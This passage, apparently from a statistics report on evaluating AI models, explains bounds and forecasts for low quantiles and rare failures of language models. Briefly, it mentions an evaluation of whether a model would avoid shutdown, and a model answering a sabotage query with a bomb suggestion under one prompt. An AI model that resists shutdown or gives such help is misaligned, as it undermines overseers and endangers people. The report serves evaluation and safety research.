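
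Models B and C from the beginning of this report show why some errors are unavoidable. Suppose their scores are the true accuracies of two populations of users. In population B, 90% of users have an accuracy of 0.90 and 10% have 0.60. In population C, half have 0.78 and half have 0.96.

If the evaluator tests two items per user, 76.5% of users in both populations get two right answers, 21% get one and 2.5% get none. These shares depend only on the averages of p and p², which are the same in B and C because the two populations have the same mean and standard deviation. With two items per user, the evaluator therefore could not distinguish a 10% quantile of 0.60 from one of 0.78, even with an infinite number of users. A third item per user makes the populations distinguishable in principle, but the share of users with each score differs between them by less than 0.6 percentage points.

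In such cases, more than one distribution fits the data equally well, and reporting only one of them gives a false impression of precision. An evaluator could instead report the range of low quantiles across the distributions that fit. These methods recover only the distribution, so they don't identify which users are in its tail.

### Errors in labels and automatic graders

More items reduce random noise, but they don't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a grader marks a share a of right answers as wrong and a share b of wrong answers as right. A unit with true accuracy p then has an expected score of

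$$(1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If a grader marks correct answers wrong at rate a and wrong answers correct at rate b, and both rates are the same for all units, the scores move closer together. With a = b = 5%, true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50 become 0.86 and 0.50. A lenient grader with a = 0 and b = 30% turns them into 0.93 and 0.65, which makes the low end look much better than it is. An evaluator who knows a and b can correct each score by subtracting b and dividing by 1 − a − b.

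Errors distort the tail more when they are concentrated in a few units. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at each of 100 tasks, but the checking program wrongly rejects every correct result on 12 of them. Those 12 tasks score 0, so the observed 10% quantile is 0 instead of about 0.9. Conversely, wrongly accepting failed results can hide a real tail. On Thinkingbox, a checker that tested only whether an attempt ended normally would have counted many failures as successes.

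*Flaw or Artifact?* measured a case of the first kind, in which the units are prompt templates and rigid scoring caused much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. Using a language model as the judge reduced the problem there, but it isn't a complete solution because a language model can also be more lenient with some units than others.

Annotators can cause similar problems. *WILDS* cites research on language tasks in which models did well on examples from annotators common in the training data but badly on examples from annotators absent from it. If different annotators label different users' items, a user's low score may partly reflect the annotator's habits.

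The methods in this section can't correct such errors, because they treat a consistently mismarked task as one the model consistently fails. Someone has to check a sample of the marks by hand to find them. The sample should include answers that were marked correct, some of them from high-scoring units, where a lenient grader may have passed a wrong answer. Checking only the failures in the lowest-scoring units can only raise the low quantile, because it can uncover right answers marked wrong but not the reverse.

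## Bounds for many quantiles and many models at once

Even with a reliable grader and many items per unit, a low quantile can look better than it is if the analyst chose which one to report after seeing the scores. The exact interval and the lower tolerance bound assume that the analyst fixed one model and one quantile beforehand. An analyst who reports the best of ten models, or the most favorable of several quantiles, needs a stricter bound.

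### The best of ten equal models

Suppose ten training methods are equally good. Each one's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so each has a 10% quantile of 0.857. An analyst trains every method 29 times, uses the third-lowest score as the sample 10% quantile, and picks the method with the highest one. That method wins only because its bad runs happened to be milder than the others'. Its sample quantile is typically about 0.861, and about 19% of new runs would fall below that score, rather than 10% (author's calculation).

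A lower bound has the same problem. With 29 runs, the lowest score is a 95% lower bound for the 10% quantile, and for a single method it is too high 4.7% of the time. If the ten sets of runs are independent, at least one of the ten bounds is too high with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{10} \approx 38\%$$

The methods all have the same true quantile, so if any of their bounds is wrong, the highest one is wrong. An analyst who reports the highest bound is therefore wrong 38% of the time, even though the bound's stated confidence level is 95%.

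Inspecting several quantiles of one model is less harmful, because bounds from the same runs tend to fail together. If each of four bounds fails 5% of the time, at least one fails between 5% and 20% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to divide the error allowance among the bounds. If each of ten bounds fails at most 0.5% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, however the models' scores are related. For the 10% quantile, ten models would then require 51 runs each, compared with 29 for a single model. A hundred models would require 73 runs each, so the number of runs per model grows slowly as models are added (author's calculation).

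When the units are training runs, using fresh runs for the bound can require even fewer runs in total. The analyst can choose a method using 20 runs of each, then train only that method another 29 times and compute the bound from the new runs, which were not used to make the choice. That takes 229 runs in total, compared with 510.

### Quantile Risk Control, step by step

Dividing the allowance doesn't work well for someone who wants to examine every quantile. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell and colleagues instead bound the whole distribution once and derive everything else from that bound. They work with losses. For scores, the method has four steps:

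1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Give each score X₍ₖ₎ a ceiling cₖ on the share of all units that score below it. The ceilings must all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error allowance.
3. Read off a lower bound for any quantile or tail mean.
4. With m candidate models, repeat this for each one using δ/m in place of δ.

The second step doesn't require knowing the distribution of scores. If scores are continuous, the share of units below the k-th lowest score has the same distribution as the k-th lowest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The ceilings therefore depend only on n, k and δ, and ties make them more conservative.

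To bound the 10% quantile from below, the analyst takes the highest score whose ceiling is below 10%. Fewer than 10% of units fall below that score, so the quantile is at least that score.

A bound on the tail mean comes from the worst distribution that the ceilings allow. A share c₁ of units might score below everything in the sample, so the calculation gives them the lowest possible score, X₍₀₎, which is 0 for accuracy. The next c₂ − c₁ of units get X₍₁₎, and so on until the lowest share u is full:

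$$M(u) \ge \frac{1}{u}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\big(\min(c_{k+1},u)-\min(c_k,u)\big)\,X_{(k)}, \qquad c_0=0,\; c_{n+1}=1$$

Because the ceilings all hold at once, the analyst can decide which quantile to report after seeing the results. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) likewise derives bounds for the mean, quantiles and tail means from one band without splitting the error allowance between them. Dividing δ among the candidate models keeps the bounds valid for the chosen model too, whatever rule the analyst uses to choose it.

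### What the different bounds cost

A simple way to set the ceilings is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which adds the same margin to every observed share:

$$c_k = \frac{k-1}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The DKW bound allows the probability of scoring below the lowest observed score to be as large as the full margin. At 95% confidence, this margin is above 10% until n reaches 150, so with fewer runs the bound gives no information about the lowest tenth of scores.

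*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that a band whose width varies can be more powerful. With 500 scores, the share of units below the middle score has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, while the share below the lowest score has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The DKW margin of 5.5 points is reasonable at the middle score but far too large at the lowest (author's calculation).

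Berk–Jones bounds adapt to this difference. They give every score the same small chance γ of exceeding its ceiling, and use the largest γ for which the chance of any score exceeding its ceiling is at most δ. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) explains how to build such bands from the beta distribution, which describes the k-th lowest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. The ceiling for the lowest score is 1 − γ^(1/n).

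The next table gives the smallest number of runs per model for which the lowest score is a valid lower bound, with 95% overall confidence. The Berk–Jones figures are upper limits based only on the fact that γ is at least δ/n, so the exact requirements are lower (author's calculation).

| Bound | Models | 10% quantile | 5% quantile | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantile | 1 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
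| Berk–Jones | 1 | at most 69 | at most 157 | at most 984 |
| DKW | 1 | 150 | 600 | 14,979 |
| One quantile | 10 | 51 | 104 | 528 |
| Berk–Jones | 10 | at most 94 | at most 208 | at most 1,236 |
| DKW | 10 | 265 | 1,060 | 26,492 |

Each required sample size less than doubles when we compare ten models instead of one. Using the DKW inequality instead of a bound for a single quantile multiplies the required sample size by about five at the 10% level and by 50 at the 1% level.

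An analyst who has already fixed the quantile should therefore use the single-quantile bound. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses such a bound to test whether each candidate setting meets a requirement.

Berk–Jones bounds still use part of the error allowance on the middle and top of the distribution. Snell and colleagues therefore propose truncated versions. One drops the ceilings for scores too high to affect the tail, which allows tighter ceilings for the rest. Another also drops the very lowest scores, for analysts who want the average of the quantiles between, say, 5% and 15%. Either version loses useful information about the part it drops. *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Dümbgen and Wellner, 2014) instead refines the Berk–Jones method to combine its strengths with those of equal-width bands.

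### Results on labelled photographs

Snell and colleagues' main comparison used MS-COCO, a set of photographs that can each contain objects from up to 80 classes. For each photograph, a trained network rates every class, and the predictor lists the classes rated above a cutoff. The score is the average of the share of classes present that the predictor lists and the share of absent classes that it leaves out.

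The 500 candidates were different cutoffs. Each of the 1,000 trials used 500 photographs to compute the bounds and 1,500 others to test the chosen cutoff. Each method chose the cutoff with the best guarantee for the measure in question, at 95% confidence across all 500 cutoffs. The table shows the guaranteed score followed by the actual one, both converted from the published losses.

| Bound | 10% quantile | Average of the 5% to 15% quantiles | 10% tail mean |
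|---|---|---|---|
| Single-quantile | 0.834 / 0.868 | 0.811 / 0.862 | 0.546 / 0.792 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.821 / 0.866 | 0.811 / 0.862 | 0.547 / 0.792 |
| Best truncated Berk–Jones | – | 0.818 / 0.863 | 0.581 / 0.793 |
| Equal-width (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.713 / 0.850 | 0.419 / 0.856 | 0.029 / 0.772 |

In the last two columns, the single-quantile method bounds a grid of quantiles and divides the error allowance among them. The equal-width row uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is closely related to DKW.

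The equal-width guarantee for the tail mean is nearly worthless because each cutoff gets an error allowance of 0.01%, which makes the DKW margin 9.6 percentage points. The calculation must then assume that 96% of the lowest tenth scores zero.

With only one cutoff, the single-quantile bound for the 10% quantile would be the 39th-lowest of the 500 scores. Allowing for 500 cutoffs moves it down to the 27th-lowest, while the DKW bound is the third-lowest (author's calculation). The shape of the bound therefore matters more here than the number of cutoffs.

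The actual scores differ much less than the guarantees, because most methods produced similar cutoffs. A better bound therefore mainly gives a stronger guarantee for nearly the same predictor. With Berk–Jones bounds, choosing the cutoff by its guaranteed 10% quantile instead of its guaranteed mean raised the guaranteed quantile from 0.797 to 0.821 but lowered the guaranteed mean from 0.912 to 0.899.

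The bounds were also very conservative. The guarantees for the last two measures failed in at most one trial in 1,000, although the method allows failures in 5%. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity of the cutoffs. Dividing the allowed failure rate among the candidates leaves much of it unused when they are nearly the same. The division is valid however the candidates are related, contrary to the paper's statement that it assumes independence.

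### Separate data for choosing and bounding

When the units are users or test examples, fresh data may be hard to get, so the analyst might set aside part of the existing data for the final bound. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares this approach with a method that uses all the data both to choose a group of models and to bound their distributions. The method widens the confidence bands to account for having chosen the models on the same data, and it limits the expected share of reported models whose bands miss the true distribution.

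Their formulas can be used to compare how many scores each method requires. Suppose an analyst picks one of ten models and wants a two-sided DKW band with a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Splitting the data in half requires 370 scores per model, and Farzaneh and Simeone's method requires 457. Dividing the error allowance by ten requires 300, and all ten bands then hold at once. At this confidence level, their method gives narrower bands than dividing the error allowance only when the analyst reports at least 16 models (author's calculation).

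### Choosing prompts for a language model

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applied these bounds to prompts, the instructions that a developer adds to every user's question. The method keeps only the prompts whose bound meets a requirement. The developer can then use the same data to pick the most helpful of these, because the bounds hold for all the candidates at once. If no prompt qualifies, the method returns none.

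Their main test used 20 candidate prompts, 3,500 user queries and Flan-T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters that is now several generations old. One automatic rater measured how toxic each response was, from 0 to 1, and another measured helpfulness. The requirement was that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity of 0.05 or less, with 95% confidence. If the score is 1 minus the toxicity, its 7.5% quantile must be at least 0.95.

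The prompt with the highest average helpfulness failed the requirement on separate test data, while the prompt that the method selected met it. In one example, a query about sabotaging a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under the most helpful prompt on average and refused under the selected one. The guarantee covers only the toxicity rating. The selected prompt's measured average helpfulness is likely to be a little too high, for the same reason as the score of the best of the ten equal models.

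### Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control

A bound that covers every quantile is looser than necessary for someone who wants only one measure, such as the tail mean. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, try to avoid this looseness by bounding the chosen measure directly.

The n observed scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 bins. If m future units come from the same population and there are no ties, every possible set of counts of future units in the bins is equally likely. With two observed scores and two future units, for example, there are six possible sets of counts, so both future units score below the lower observed score with probability 1/6.

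For each set of counts, the method gives every future unit the lowest score in its bin and calculates the tail mean or other measure. The 90% lower bound is the highest value that the measure reaches in at least 90% of the sets. When there are too many sets to list, the method samples them at random.

The experiments ran 1,000 trials per setting, using 200 scores to set the bound and 500 units for testing. On MS-COCO, the score was the share of objects in a photograph that the predictor listed. The predictor had to list enough classes for the average of the score's 5% to 15% quantiles to reach 0.6, with 90% confidence.

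| MS-COCO result | Truncated Berk–Jones | Occupancy-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that met the requirement | 100% | 90.4% |
| Average distance from the required 0.6 | 0.309 | 0.066 |
| Average number of classes listed | 5.09 | 3.12 |

The distance from the requirement fell by 78.64%, and the lists became 38.8% shorter because the predictor needed fewer extra classes for safety. This was the largest improvement in the main comparison. For the same measure on Go Emotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, the distance fell by only about 36%, from 0.398 to 0.254. Another method, which relies on a large-sample approximation, met the tail-mean requirement in only about 84% of trials on each of three tasks.

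Shi and colleagues claim that their guarantee holds for any sample size, but their proof has a gap. It treats the counts as independent of the scores that define the bins. If those scores are unusually high, more future units fall below them, so the counts depend on the scores. The gap doesn't matter for a single quantile, because the ranking of the sets doesn't depend on the exact scores. It may matter for an average such as the tail mean, where the ranking can depend on them.

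For the ordinary mean of a very large test set, the bound matches one that Learned-Miller and Thomas proposed in 2020. According to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026), the 2020 bound's validity was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. The tail mean needs a separate proof. In the published tests on real data, the method met the stated rate in every setting of the main comparison.

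The guarantee also applies only to the particular batch of test units, not to the whole population, unless the batch is very large. The step that chooses a setting requires that moving the setting in one direction never lowers any unit's score. Lowering the cutoff for listing a class meets this requirement when the score counts only the objects found, but changing a prompt generally doesn't.

### When the test units come from elsewhere

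These guarantees all assume that the test units come independently from the population that will use the model. If next year's users differ from this year's, a 95% bound may fail far more than 5% of the time. Snell and colleagues offer no correction for this, and Shi and colleagues leave it to future work.

Zollo and colleagues handle one kind of change, in which the mix of queries shifts but the distribution of scores for any given query stays the same. The developer needs scored queries from the old population and unscored ones from the new. The method trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses it to estimate the ratio of each query's frequency in the new population to its frequency in the old. It then keeps each scored query with a probability proportional to that ratio, computes the bound from the queries it keeps, and loosens the bound to allow for errors in the ratios.

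They tested this with 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 38,961 unscored ones that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The median toxicity of responses to the hostile queries was 0.00083. The uncorrected upper bound on this median was 0.00078, which was too low. The corrected bound, 0.01541, held but was nearly 19 times the actual value. This test was for the median, so it doesn't show how loose a corrected bound on the tail would be.

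Deploying a model can also change the population, for instance when people alter their behaviour in response to its decisions. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) extends quantile guarantees to a series of settings when the population depends on which one is in use. Zollo and colleagues say it isn't clear how anyone could offer a useful bound for an arbitrary change in the population without data from the new one.

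## Failures rarer than any in the sample

The bounds in the previous section need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they give no information below the lowest score in the sample. This matters when a system handles far more requests in use than in testing. A model that answers a million requests a day could fail hundreds of times a day in a way that never appeared in a test of 1,000 requests.

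### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a system passes all n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, rounded up. The same equation gave 299 runs as the minimum for the 1% quantile. The author calculated the figures below.

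| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

These figures can still be too optimistic. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles, so 1,000 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%. A developer who repeats a 1,000-trial test until one batch is clean can't use the bound. With a true failure rate of 0.3%, each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten batches is clean.

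The same limit applies to graded scores. Suppose a method must use 1,000 scores between 0 and 1 to give a 95% lower bound for the 0.01% quantile of any population. Take a population in which every score is good, and replace one unit in 10,000 with a unit that scores 0. The 0.01% quantile is now 0, so any higher bound is wrong. But 90% of samples miss the replaced units and look like samples from the original population. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, the method must return 0 for at least 94% of samples from the original population, even though every unit in it scores well (author's calculation). Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful lower bound for a quantile this low from 1,000 scores.

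*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the same problem for failure rates. When the rate is far below 1/n, a random sample of size n nearly always contains no failures, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

To estimate failures rarer than any in the sample, an evaluator needs more than the sample alone. One option is to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution and extrapolate. Another is to focus testing on cases that come closer to failing, then correct the estimate for that selection.

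### Extrapolating from the worst scores

Extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, which usually deals with maxima, so let x measure how bad a result is and let S(x) be the share of units worse than x. A low quantile of the score is then a high quantile of x. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of n independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three kinds of distribution as n grows. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is

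$$F(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

Far into the upper tail, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε. It follows that

$$\log S(x) \approx -\frac{x}{\beta} + \frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

so a plot of log S against x is nearly a straight line. The evaluator fits a line to the worst observed values and extends it to shares smaller than 1/n.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this argument to forecast how a language model will behave over many more queries than its developers can test. A single response either shows an unwanted behaviour or doesn't. But each query also has a probability p of producing the behaviour, so even a test in which every response was acceptable can reveal which queries came closest to a failure. The method has four steps:

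1. Measure p for each query in a small sample.
2. Convert it to ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest values of ψ and fit a line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. For n queries, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert the result back to a probability. (The published formula has the sign of b reversed.)

If a query's score is 1 − p, the forecast is for the 1/n quantile of the scores. On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 0.01% (10⁻⁴) and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1% (10⁻³). Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its value. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a p above 10^(−2.25), or 0.56%, one in 100,000 will have a p above 2.1%, and one in a million will have a p above 5.4%.

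### Where to cut, and what the line misses

The evaluator must choose how many of the worst values to use. With k values, the slope of the line has a relative standard error of about 1/√k at best, which is 32% for k = 10. In the example above, an error of that size in either direction moves the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 2.1% to 0.9% or 3.9% (author's calculation). Using the worst 100 of 1,000 queries would reduce the standard error to 10%, but many of those 100 would be fairly ordinary queries, and the theory applies only to the extreme tail.

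The tail may not be straight yet even among the ten worst values. The maxima of a normal distribution approach a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a normal tail keeps bending downwards. Suppose a line is drawn through the values that one unit in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed in a normal distribution. Extended to one in a million, the line reaches a value that only about one in 27 million exceed (author's calculation), so it makes failures look about 27 times too common. Repeating the fit with several cut-offs is a sensible precaution. If the forecast changes a lot, it depends on the arbitrary choice of cut-off. If it doesn't, the line fits the observed tail well, but the tail could still change shape further out.

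The extrapolation fails when the rarest failures have a separate cause. Suppose one in 100,000 queries in the example contains an unusual character that makes the model fail every time. For one query in a million, the line forecasts a p of 5.4%, but the true value is 100%. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none with the character, and a sample of 10,000 still has a 90% chance. The larger sample gives a more precise line through the ordinary queries, which makes the wrong forecast appear more certain. This doesn't contradict extreme value theory, which describes the limit for very large samples, where the unusual character would determine the maximum.

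### Forecasts from 1,000 queries to 90,000

Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all now several generations old. They had 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 subjects on which a model should refuse to help. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence, which they could calculate without sampling responses.

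The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the ψ values missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. When the sample had 900 queries and the forecast was for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of settings. If the 72% and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average (author's calculation).

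The baseline was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, which suggests that the true tail often lies between the two. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they reached. A tail that bends downwards would produce this pattern.

They also forecast how often p, here the probability of a single keyword, would exceed thresholds that fewer than one query per sample exceeded on average. The straight line's forecasts were off by an average of 0.80 orders of magnitude, and the baseline's by 3.66. Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random samples per setting cut these errors to 0.38 and 3.45. Averaging removes errors that differ from sample to sample but not those that every sample shares, so about half of the straight line's error came from random variation between samples, while nearly all of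 the baseline's came from fitting the wrong curve.

Forecasts were more accurate in a test with multiple-choice questions, for example about whether an AI system would avoid being shut down. The units were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude for the forecasts and 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had raised p above 0.5, the errors were 0.19 for the forecasts and 0.28 for the baseline.

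The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested, and a separate kind of failure could appear at each one. They also assumed that the later queries come from the same distribution, which rules out people who adapt their queries to the model.

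### Reaching a rare event in steps

An evaluator can avoid extrapolating by generating cases that are progressively closer to failure. Let b₁ > b₂ > b₃ be scores on the way down to a failure threshold t. A case that scores t or less must also have passed each of the higher marks, so

$$P(X \le t) = P(X \le b_1)\,P(X \le b_2 \mid X \le b_1)\,P(X \le b_3 \mid X \le b_2)\,P(X \le t \mid X \le b_3)$$

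If each factor is 10%, the product is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Each factor is common enough to measure with a modest sample:

1. Test 1,000 random cases. The 100th-lowest score becomes b₁, which marks the worst 10% of all cases.
2. Make small random changes to the worst 100 cases, and reject any change that raises the score above b₁. A further rule accepts changes at rates that preserve the original distribution. Continue until there are 900 new cases, which with the 100 old ones make up a sample of 1,000 from the worst 10%.
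3. The 100th-lowest score in this sample becomes b₂, which marks the worst 1% of all cases. Generate another 900 cases below it in the same way.
4. The next 100th-lowest score is b₃, which marks the worst 0.1%. Generate 900 more cases and count how many of the 1,000 score t or less. If 100 do, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01%.

The whole chain takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 tests. A random sample of 3,700 cases would have a 69% chance of containing no failures. If the cases at each step were independent, the chain's estimate would have a relative standard error of about 19%, and ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 tests to match it (author's calculation). In practice the chain is less precise, because cases descended from the same ancestor resemble each other.

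Errors at each step multiply. If the last three factors are each 5% but the sampler makes them look like 10%, the final estimate is eight times too high. Ties can make the estimate too low, for example when so many cases share the score b₁ that 18% score b₁ or less, but the step is still counted as 10%.

The chain also works only if scores get worse as it approaches a failure. If a model fails on one exact word and behaves normally on every similar word, the sampler has no falling scores to follow towards that word. Both this method and the straight line would probably miss the failure caused by the unusual character in the earlier example.

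### A benchmark with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on rare events whose true probabilities were known. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple distributions of random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 inputs.

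Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the event more common, then gives each occurrence less weight. An occurrence on an input that is 1,000 times as common under the new distribution counts as a thousandth of one. Two other methods extrapolated from the numbers inside the model. One of them, QLD, splits each of n internal states into two parts and recombines them in all n² ways, which gives a fair estimate only if the parts are independent. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

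However, the scoring rule couldn't handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped the adjustment, fixed a bug in the published QLD code and used a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling then did far worse than QLD, because it often found no example of the rarest events and returned zero.

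Parulekar and Liu's own method is a chain that keeps 40% of its cases at each step, so it takes about 23 steps to reach a probability of one in a billion (author's calculation). It changes the model's internal states rather than its inputs, drawing them from a distribution fitted to states that real inputs produced. It beat QLD on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were roughly equal. QLD won when the penalty for underestimates was much heavier, because QLD tends to overestimate.

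The "true" probabilities also have sampling error. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, their method no longer consistently beat QLD under equal penalties.

### Runs that agree and are wrong

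Parulekar and Liu then ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets to measure how much of the error came from chance. The five estimates were usually very close together. The table gives standard deviations in orders of magnitude, so 0.10 is a factor of about 1.3 and 3.1 is a factor of more than 1,000.

| | Parulekar and Liu's chain | QLD |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between runs on the same target (median in each setting) | 0.00 to 0.10 | at most 0.04 |
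| Spread of the average error across targets | 0.7 to 3.1 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

The 264 targets include 24 that were added because the chain had badly underestimated them before, which widens the spread across targets in three of the ten settings. But in each of the ten settings, variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance. An evaluator who ran the chain five times on one target could get five estimates that were within 30% of each other but all wrong by a factor of 1,000.

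The five runs give similar results because they share the same fitted distribution, and a new seed changes only the random draws from it. Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of distribution matters by varying the thickness of its tails for 12 targets on the hexadecimal inputs.

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (thickest tails) | 0 of 12 |
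| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom (their choice) | 1 of 12 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal (thinnest tails) | 11 of 12 |

On two other kinds of input, the choice made little difference. Standard checks didn't reveal the problem either, because the sampler accepted changes at the intended rate even in runs that ended with severe underestimates. So agreement between runs shows that an evaluator has used enough random draws, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate.

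These experiments used models with at most four layers, and the errors might be smaller or larger in current models. The reasoning applies to models of any size, because repeating a calculation can't correct an assumption built into it.

### RARETRAP and direct sampling

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied the chain of 10% steps to much larger models. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's responses. It uses a small second model to turn 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, and changes the numbers slightly to get a similar prompt. The main failures measured were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition.

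They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two commercial ones. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused a failure, they stopped and reported that share. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, and the other 24 needed two to four levels. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive marks were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The final estimate was 0.0335%, which matches the product of three steps of 10% and a last step of 33.5%.

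When prompts were built from the same small model, the open-weight models' estimated probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The probability also depends on which small model is used to build the prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own tokens and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's. Because of this, and because real users don't write prompts this way, Eshra and colleagues present the results as comparisons under controlled conditions.

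Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct random sampling in four of the settings, with five runs of RARETRAP in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual estimates. This is better evidence than agreement between runs, because direct sampling doesn't depend on the chain. But the comparison covers only events common enough to sample directly, and Eshra and colleagues limit their claims of accuracy to that range.

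### Checking an estimate without the true rate

When an event is too rare to sample directly, an evaluator can test the method on a more common version of it. RARETRAP's comparison with direct sampling did this, as did Jones and colleagues, who used 1,000 queries to forecast results that could be checked with 90,000 others. Such a test can rule out methods that fail even on easy cases. A method that passes could still be wrong about the event of interest if something changes between the rarest event tested and that one.

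Logical consistency is easier to check. Every response that reaches 100,000 tokens has already passed 20,000, so responses that reach 100,000 can't be more common than those that reach 20,000. Yet Eshra and colleagues report 0.93% for 20,000 tokens and 1.5% for 100,000 with Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and 0.39% for 20,000 and 0.76% for 32,768 with Qwen3-14B. Unless the later tests used a different random mapping from numbers to prompts, at least one estimate in each pair is wrong. The discrepancies are less than a factor of two, which is tolerable for many purposes, but a single RARETRAP estimate evidently isn't precise enough to quote to three digits.

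Another check is to plant a failure. A developer could alter a copy of the system so that it fails on one kind of request that makes up a known share of all requests, say one in 100,000, and ask someone unaware of the change to estimate the failure rate. If their method misses the planted failure, it could also miss a natural one like it, and even a method that finds it may miss other kinds of failure.

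It also helps to compare estimates from methods with different assumptions. If a fitted line gives one in a million and a chain gives one in 10,000, at least one of them is badly wrong. Five runs of either method alone would not have revealed this. Within a single method, the evaluator can vary the cut-off or the thickness of the tail and publish the range of results. For the hexadecimal inputs, that range would have covered several orders of magnitude, and readers would have known not to rely on any single figure.

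Targeted sampling can be useful even if its probability estimate is wrong. If it finds a real input that makes the system fail, the developer knows the failure exists and can try to fix it. Finding an artificial internal state that causes a failure isn't enough, because there may be no real input that produces that state. An estimate of zero may only mean that the search missed the failures.

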